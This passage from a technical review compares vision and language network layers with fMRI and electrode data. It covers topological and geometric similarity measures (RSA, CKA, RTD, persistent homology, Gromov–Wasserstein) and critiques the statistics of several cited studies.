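Image networks are the closest to the models that neuroscientists compare with visual cortex. These are the scores for ResNet18, trained on photographs in 100 classes:

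| Test | RTD | IMD | Jaccard | CKA | RSA | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Shortcuts | 1.00 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Augmentation | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.71 |

RTD matched the best measures on the first two tests, but did much worse than RSA at telling apart networks trained with different amounts of image noise. Sampling may have put it at a disadvantage. The other measures used all 5,000 test images, 50 from each class, while RTD used its usual subsets of 500, with about five images per class. An image's nearest neighbours in such a subset are often not among its nearest neighbours in the full set.

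Jaccard similarity did well in ReSi, but local extractors did poorly in Lin and Kriegeskorte's tests, although both rely on the closest neighbours. ReSi compares networks using thousands of stimuli and no measurement noise, so even the order of very small distances is reliable. An fMRI experiment with 62 images has measurement noise and far fewer stimuli, so a high rank in ReSi is a poor guide to which measure will work best on brain recordings.

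### Random walks between stimuli

A more recent entry on the same benchmark appears at first to favour topology. *From Layers to Networks* (Khandait and Gerken, 2026) uses a random walk between stimuli, in which steps to similar stimuli are more likely. It compares the probabilities of being at each stimulus after t steps, rather than the similarities themselves. It also combines the walks for several layers, so that one score can compare whole networks. Its measures achieved the best results so far at tracking differences in accuracy and outputs for both language and vision models.

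Khandait and Gerken describe these longer walks as conceptually related to topological measures, because both examine more than direct links between pairs. For their version of CKA, however, the walk does not work like a path through a neighbour graph. Let C be the table of similarities among N stimuli, centred so that every row and column adds up to 0. The table of step probabilities is

P = 1/N + αC

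where 1/N is added to every entry and α is small enough to keep all the probabilities from going below zero. The walker can therefore jump to stimuli of only average similarity, with probability 1/N. Because the rows and columns of C add up to 0, the probabilities after t steps are

Pᵗ = 1/N + αᵗCᵗ

The constant and the factor αᵗ don't affect CKA, so the new score is CKA applied to Cᵗ. Raising C to a power leaves its principal components unchanged but exaggerates the differences in their sizes. If the first component is twice as large as the second in C, it is eight times as large in C³. Longer walks therefore give more weight to the directions in which the responses vary most. Any benefit from taking more steps with this version of CKA comes from emphasising the large-scale layout of the stimuli rather than which ones are neighbours.

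## Comparing model layers with brain data

In the identification tests, the right answer was always among the candidates. But when a researcher compares the layers of a vision network with a brain area, probably none of the layers matches the area exactly. The aim is to find out which layer comes closest and how much it still differs from the area.

### From recordings to scores

van den Bosch, Golan and colleagues (2025), in *A Python Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, divide RSA into four steps: estimating the response patterns, computing the distances, comparing the RDMs and testing the result statistically. With a topological transform added, the full procedure is:

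1. Show the same stimuli to the brain and the model, and record the response patterns in the brain area and in each layer.
2. Estimate the distances between patterns, correcting the brain distances for noise.
3. Apply the geo-topological transform to the brain RDM, or to both RDMs.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the brain matrix and each layer's matrix.
5. Resample the people and the stimuli to estimate how much the scores would vary in a new experiment.
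6. Judge the scores against the noise ceiling, which is the score that a perfect model could expect with data this noisy.

Noise correction is especially important when a comparison depends on which stimuli are neighbours. If the noise is independent and equally strong for every stimulus, it adds the same amount to every squared distance on average and leaves their order intact. van den Bosch and colleagues show that correlated noise can change the order. Noise might be correlated when two images appear close together in the same scanning run. With 100 voxels and a noise variance of 1 in each, a pair of images with independent noise and a true squared distance of 50 will have a measured squared distance of about 250. A pair with a true squared distance of 100 but noise correlated at 0.5 will have a measured one of about 200. A neighbour graph could then link the second pair but not the first.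 Multiplying differences from separate runs removes this error on average.

The corrected estimates are sometimes negative when the true distance is near zero. van den Bosch and colleagues recommend keeping the negative values, because replacing them with zeros brings back some of the bias. Ranking and the geo-topological transform can handle negative values. Dijkstra's algorithm and persistent homology need distances of zero or more, so an analyst who uses them has to accept some bias.

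The transform also creates many ties, which affects the choice of rank correlation. Schütt and colleagues recommend ρa, the average Spearman correlation over all the ways of breaking the ties. Suppose a layer orders the distances exactly as the brain does, and the analyst transforms the brain RDM with l = 0.40 and u = 0.65. The ordinary Spearman correlation is 0.95 if the analyst leaves the layer's RDM unchanged and 1 if they transform it the same way. ρa is 0.89 in both cases, so predicting ties does not raise a model's score.

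### Distances, connections and predicted shapes

A layer can predict the distances in a brain area well and the neighbours badly, or the reverse. In this invented example, the numbers rank the pairs of stimuli from closest (1) to furthest apart (6):

| Pair | Brain area | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat–dog | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Car–bus | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Dog–car | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Cat–car | 4 | 5 | 4 |
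| Dog–bus | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Cat–bus | 6 | 3 | 6 |

Layer B predicts the brain area's distances much better than layer A, with a rank correlation of 0.94 against 0.43. But if the two closest pairs count as neighbours, layer A has the same neighbours as the brain area, while layer B has the dog and car as neighbours instead of the car and bus. Setting the brain area's two smallest distances to 0 and the rest to 1 makes layer A the better match, with a ρa of 0.69, the highest possible here, against 0.51 for layer B.

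Lin and Kriegeskorte point out that such reversals can happen only when the models do not fully explain the distances, which is true of current models of visual cortex. The model that scores higher on connections is the better one only if the brain's large distances are unimportant, which is the assumption behind compressing them.

To test a theory that predicts only a shape, such as a ring of eight gratings, an analyst can correlate the brain RDM with a matrix that has 0 for the eight neighbouring pairs and 1 for the rest. If the responses form a perfect ring, ρa is 0.61. But the matrix for a rival theory, an open line, scores 0.54 on the same responses because the two matrices differ in only one pair. With 40 gratings, the scores are 0.146 and 0.142, and noise could easily hide the difference. Shortest paths distinguish the two theories much better, since the first and last gratings are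 one step apart on a ring and 39 steps apart on a line. Persistent homology can also test for the loop directly.

Lin and Kriegeskorte suggest several cases with clear predictions, including gratings that vary in orientation and fineness, patterns that move in different directions at different speeds, and the head-direction systems of mice and fruit flies. Nobody has a comparably simple prediction for photographs of objects.

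### Resampling and the noise ceiling

A difference between two layers may depend on the particular people and images in the experiment. Resampling both with replacement imitates a new experiment, but Schütt and colleagues found that the simple version counts measurement noise three times. Suppose the variance of a score has a component of 1 from the choice of people, 2 from the choice of stimuli and 3 from noise, so the true total is 6. Resampling only the people gives 1 + 3 = 4, and resampling only the stimuli gives 2 + 3 = 5. Resampling both gives 1 + 2 + 9 = 12. Their corrected estimate combines the three results:

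2 × (4 + 5) − 12 = 6

Without the correction, real differences between layers are harder to detect. If a model has adjustable parameters, such as weights for its units, Schütt and colleagues also fit those parameters on some people and stimuli and test the model on others.

The noise ceiling shows how much of a model's shortfall comes from the model rather than from noise in the brain data. Analysts usually estimate it as a range. The lower end is the average correlation between each person's matrix and the mean of everyone else's. The upper end includes the person in the mean, which inflates the correlation. Suppose the matrices of any two people correlate at 0.2, and their disagreement is all independent noise. A perfect model would then score 0.45. With 24 people, the estimated range is 0.41 to 0.48. With four people, it is 0.29 to 0.63, so a layer that scores 0.35 might be close to the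 ceiling or only a little more than halfway to it.

The noise ceiling has to be recomputed after a topological transform because the transform may change how well different people's brain data agree. For example, if a layer's score rises from 0.30 to 0.35 while the ceiling rises from 0.40 to 0.55, the layer falls from 75% of the ceiling to 64%.

*Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) proposes a different benchmark, the average similarity between one animal and each of the others. This similarity must be corrected for noise in both animals. In the example above, the uncorrected similarity between two people is 0.2. A noise-free model could reach that score even if its RDM correlated at only 0.45 with the true one.

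### False neighbours from voxels

Averaging within voxels can change which stimuli appear to be neighbours, and more repetitions do not correct this. Suppose a brain area has four neurons, and each of two voxels averages two of them:

| Stimulus | Four neurons | Two voxels |
|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 0, 2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| B | (0, 4, 2, 2) | (2, 2) |
| C | (4, 0, 4, 2) | (2, 3) |

A is 2 from C and 5.7 from B in the neurons, but 1 from C and 0 from B in the voxels. Averaging changes A's nearest neighbour from C to B and, by placing A and B at the same point, creates a self-intersection absent from the neurons.

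Real voxels contain far more neurons, which makes the distortion more systematic. Averaging preserves changes that all the neurons in a voxel share, but it shrinks changes that are independent across neurons by a factor of the square root of the number of neurons, or tenfold for 100 neurons. Stimuli that differ in how strongly they drive the whole area therefore look too far apart compared with stimuli that differ in the fine pattern of activity they evoke. van den Bosch and colleagues describe subtracting each pattern's mean as a partial remedy, but warn that this can also remove real differences between stimuli.

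Electrodes have a different bias, because they record few neurons and may pick up some types more readily than others. Schütt and colleagues suggest including the measurement process in the model. For fMRI, this means averaging nearby units in a network layer before computing its RDM, with the size of the averaging area as an adjustable parameter. Without this step, a layer may fail to match a brain area only because its units are not voxels, so it is sensible to do this before any topological comparison.

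### Humans, monkeys and GoogLeNet

Few studies have compared network layers with brains topologically. In separate tests, Lin and Kriegeskorte matched brain regions to the same regions in other people, and layers to the same layers in other copies of a network. *TopoAlign* (2026), a visual tool for comparing representations through simplified graphs, claims to be the first application of topological data analysis to representation alignment, but several methods, including RTD, came earlier. Its examples involve only language and multimodal models.

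Brown and Farivar did test layers against brain data. They used two RDMs from a well-known 2008 study of the inferior temporal cortex, a high-level visual area, for the same 92 images. One was the average of fMRI data from four humans, and the other was the average of electrode recordings from two monkeys. They computed six more RDMs from layers of GoogLeNet, an image classifier. They then compared every pair of RDMs in the following way:

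1. Draw 92 images at random with replacement, using the same draw for both systems.
2. Compute a persistence diagram for each system from the images drawn.
3. Repeat this 100 times, which gives 100 pairs of diagrams.
4. Add up the bottleneck distances between all the diagrams of the same system.
5. Randomly swap the two diagrams within some of the pairs and add up the distances again, 1,000 times in all.

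If the two systems have different shapes, swapping their diagrams mixes unlike ones and raises the total. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a total below the original. Among the models that do not differ significantly from the brain, the best is the one whose diagrams are closest to the brain's, provided the 95% confidence interval for its distance lies entirely below those of its rivals.

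The human and monkey representations differed in both clusters and loops (p < 0.001), although the 2008 study had concluded that the two species represent the images similarly. The results are compatible because two representations can be similar without being identical. The 2008 study showed that the two RDMs were more alike than unrelated ones, while the new test rejects the hypothesis that their shapes are the same.

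The p-value is also weaker evidence than it appears, because all 100 diagrams for each species come from one RDM. Suppose the lifetimes of the main loops in two RDMs differ by one standard deviation of the resampled lifetimes, which would be unremarkable. With 100 resamples per system, the difference between the average lifetimes has a standard error of only 0.14 standard deviations, so it would appear as a seven-sigma result. Drawing more resamples would make the result look even stronger without adding any new data. Comparing two separate groups of humans in the same way would be a useful check, but Brown and Farivar could not do this because they had only one average RDM per species.

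They also could not separate the effect of species from that of recording method. They measured distance as √(2(1 − r)), where r is the correlation between two patterns, and noise pulls correlations towards 0. If the patterns for two images have a true correlation of 0.5, their true distance is 1. Noise that reduces all correlations to 30% of their true value makes the distance 1.30, and noise that reduces them to 80% makes it 1.10. Both levels of noise preserve the order of the distances, so they don't affect a rank correlation. But the clusters merge at higher thresholds in the noisier data, and the procedure has no step to rescale the distances. A difference in noise between fMRI and electrodes could therefore account for some or all of the difference in clusters.

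Averaging may also have hidden variation within each species. If two images are 0.6 apart in one monkey and 1.4 apart in the other, their average distance is 1.0, which matches neither monkey.

Brown and Farivar also drew a neighbour graph for each species at the threshold where its longest-lived loop appears. In the monkey graph, 54 of the 92 images belonged to the piece containing the loop. Faces formed a central cluster, with branches for animal bodies and hands, and a branch of scenes extended from the loop. In the human graph, the main piece contained 81 images in two clusters, one animate and one inanimate, and the loop consisted of two sparse paths between them. Brown and Farivar think the species may attach different meanings to the same images. For example, humans might see a giraffe and a monkey as similar because both are African animals, while monkeys might see them as similar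 because both are harmless.

The loops only weakly support this explanation. The longest-lived loop outlasted the next by about 24% in humans and 15% in monkeys. If 200 loops had independent, exponentially distributed lifetimes, a gap at least as large as the human one would occur about a third of the time, and one at least as large as the monkey one about half the time. The human loop may also depend on a few images in its sparse paths. A loop that needs two particular images can appear in at most 40% of resamples, because each resample leaves out more than a third of the images.

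All six GoogLeNet layers differed significantly from the human data in both clusters and loops. The RSA results were consistent with this, as no layer's RDM correlated significantly with the human RDM. Only four layers had any loops. In the first layer, most images were isolated, while the fourth, fifth and final layers each formed one dense cluster with a few branches. Because every layer differed from the human data, the procedure could not select a best layer, and the experiment did not show whether topology can rank layers that RSA cannot separate.

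The lack of any correlation is surprising. *Task-guided cross-subject latent alignment* (2026) compared 15 layers of another image classifier, ResNet-50, with fMRI from high-level visual areas. It reduced both to a shared code of 32 numbers. For each layer, it then measured what share of the layer information preserved in the code could also be recovered from the fMRI data. This share rose steadily with depth, as expected for areas that respond to objects, faces and places. The result for GoogLeNet may therefore reflect the choice of layers or the preparation of the images rather than a fundamental mismatch with the brain.

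In the ResNet-50 study, reconstruction was worst for the intermediate layers because their responses vary along more dimensions than 32 numbers can capture. The number of dimensions also affects which loops persistent homology can detect, so two layers can have different persistence diagrams for reasons unrelated to their similarity to the brain.

Passing Brown and Farivar's test would not have shown that a layer matched a brain area. They interpret a higher p-value as greater similarity, but p-values also rise when the diagrams vary more or there are fewer resamples. A confidence interval for the distance between the layer's diagram and the brain area's would be better evidence of a match if it lay entirely below a limit set in advance, such as the typical distance between two people's diagrams. Even then, the loops in the layer and the brain area could be made of different images.

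### Three brain regions during a film

Brown and Farivar applied the same test to their film recordings, treating each time point as a stimulus. The data came from 55 people watching 3D clips. They compared three parts of the visual system: V3 (an early visual area), VO (two regions further along the ventral pathway) and PHC (two regions of the parahippocampal cortex). The loops differed significantly between all three pairs after correction for three tests. In the V3 graph, neighbouring time points had similar colours and object positions. The PHC graph had a clear structure with no obvious link to the film's contents, and the VO graph was mostly one dense cluster.

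The selection of data weakens the comparison. Five regions, two hemispheres and two clips gave 20 average RDMs, and the comparison used the one with the longest-lived significant loop for each part of the visual system. The three chosen RDMs could therefore come from different clips or hemispheres, so a difference between V3 and VO could partly reflect a difference between the clips. There were also few loops to choose from, since the average of 0.1 significant loops per diagram implies only two or three among all 20.

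Successive time points are not independent stimuli. Blood flow responds to neural activity over several seconds, while the scanner recorded a time point every two seconds, so successive patterns tend to lie close together whatever the film shows. They form a chain that closes into a loop whenever the activity returns to an earlier state. Some loops may therefore reflect the order of scenes in the film. Resampling blocks of consecutive time points, rather than single ones, would give a more realistic estimate of the uncertainty.

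### Loops in sixty vision models

In *Scale-Invariance Drives Convergence in AI and Brain Representations*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2025) compared whole models rather than layers. They measured how well the embeddings of each of 60 ConvNeXt image models predicted fMRI responses to natural scenes. In the extrastriate body area, which responds to images of bodies, the models explained between 16% and 25% of the variance. Yu and colleagues then computed the loops in each model's embeddings and in the brain data, and compared the distributions of the thresholds at which the loops appear and vanish. Models whose distributions were closer to the brain's predicted the brain responses better.

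The models' training data may explain much of this correlation. The ten best-predicting models were all trained on LAION, a family of very large collections of captioned images, and the eleven worst were all trained on the much smaller ImageNet-1K. If these two groups differed in both measures, that would produce a correlation across the 60 models even if loops were unrelated to prediction within either group.

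The loops in the brain data appeared within a narrow range of thresholds, which Yu and colleagues interpret as a sign of efficient coding. Noise could also contribute, because noise in many voxels makes all distances more alike and so narrows the range. Rerunning the analysis with responses averaged over different numbers of presentations would show how much of the narrowing is due to noise.

### Gromov–Wasserstein distance

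The Gromov–Wasserstein distance compares two sets of points without being told which points correspond. It searches for the matching that makes the distances within one set as similar as possible to the distances within the other. If C and D are the two RDMs, and Tᵢⱼ is the share of the total weight that matches point i to point j, the quantity to minimise is

Σ (Cᵢₖ − Dⱼₗ)² Tᵢⱼ Tₖₗ

over all combinations of i, j, k and l. Each point has a fixed total weight, which the matching may split among several partners. Some papers take the square root of the minimum.

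In the earlier example, the two squares differ only in that the dog and the car are swapped. If their sides are 1, matching each stimulus to itself gives a total of 0.09. Matching the dog to the car and the car to the dog reduces the total to 0, so the Gromov–Wasserstein distance, like a persistence diagram, treats the systems as identical.

Parra (2025), in *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language*, used this distance to compare a language model with fMRI data from six people who had read 243 sentences. Parra first measured how well the layers of various models predicted the responses of language areas, and divided the correlations by a noise ceiling of 0.32. The best model, opt-2.7b, reached 0.65 of the ceiling, which corresponds to a raw correlation of about 0.21. Parra then compared each of its 32 layers with each person's data:

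| Measure | Intact model | Model without word positions |
|---|---|---|
| Gromov–Wasserstein distance | Falls steadily with depth | Spikes in the internal layers |
| CKA | Rises to between 0.61 and 0.87 in the final layers | Falls to between 0.25 and 0.37 around layers 20 to 25, recovers at layer 28, then falls again |

Both measures suggest that the later layers of the intact model are closer to the brain. Removing the information about word positions made the match worse, but this does not show that brains and models represent word order alike. Parra removed the information from a model that had learned to rely on it, which may have disrupted how the model processed the sentences in many other ways. A model trained without position information would be a fairer comparison.

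Parra concludes that the model and the brain share a topology, but the Gromov–Wasserstein distance depends on all the distances between points, not just on how the points are connected. Stretching a ring into an ellipse changes the Gromov–Wasserstein distance but preserves the loop. Conversely, the distance between a thin torus and its flattened copy is small, even though the copy has one loop fewer. To support a claim about topology, Parra would need to compare neighbours, shortest paths or persistence diagrams.

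It is also unclear how much the Gromov–Wasserstein distance adds to CKA. In a regression relating both measures to the brain scores, the distance was not significant (p = 0.1), while CKA was (p < 0.01). But the coefficient for CKA was negative, which is hard to reconcile with higher CKA meaning a better match, so the regression is weak evidence about either measure.

*Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), a more recent study of the same 243 sentences, uses RSA to compare all 12 blocks of 25 small language models with the brain data. It then repeats the comparison after removing the leading principal components, to test whether a few dominant directions account for the match. A similar check would also help here, since large distances can dominate the total in the Gromov–Wasserstein distance.

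### Treating neurons as the points

Some recent comparisons treat each neuron, rather than each stimulus, as a point. Its coordinates are the neuron's responses to all the stimuli, so neurons that respond alike are neighbours. *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to compare the stages of a network with recordings from the retina and V1 of mice. The network predicts the activity of neurons in the mouse visual system from video.

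The retina's neurons formed separate clusters that corresponded to known cell types, while those of V1 formed a continuum. The network's early stages did not resemble the retina, partly because they contained a group of highly active units with no preference for any stimulus. Units in the stage just before the output formed many disconnected clusters. The output units formed a continuum like that of V1, but a larger share of them responded only briefly than in V1.

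These comparisons rest largely on plots in a few dimensions, which can distort gaps between clusters. In a follow-up, *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, the same group used the Gromov–Wasserstein distance to put a number on such differences. They trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and pushed the units of some networks to specialise in single digits. This hardly affected comparisons based on the stimuli, but it changed the arrangement of the units:

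| Similarity to ordinary networks | Ordinary networks | Specialised networks |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Gromov–Wasserstein similarity of the units | 0.958 | 0.502 |

The specialised networks were also slightly less accurate at recognising heavily blurred digits (28% versus 32%). RSA is designed to ignore which units carry the information, and topological RSA would ignore this too.

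In another experiment, more relevant to the topology of the stimuli, they selected small groups of neurons from recordings of the mouse visual system, either spread across the full range of response types or concentrated in a few. RSA and CKA scores stayed close to their maximum for both kinds of group. But for gratings in V1, the accuracy of identifying a stimulus from its nearest neighbours fell from 0.80 to 0.20 when the neurons were concentrated in a few types. The concentrated groups preserved the overall layout of the stimuli much better than the neighbour relations.
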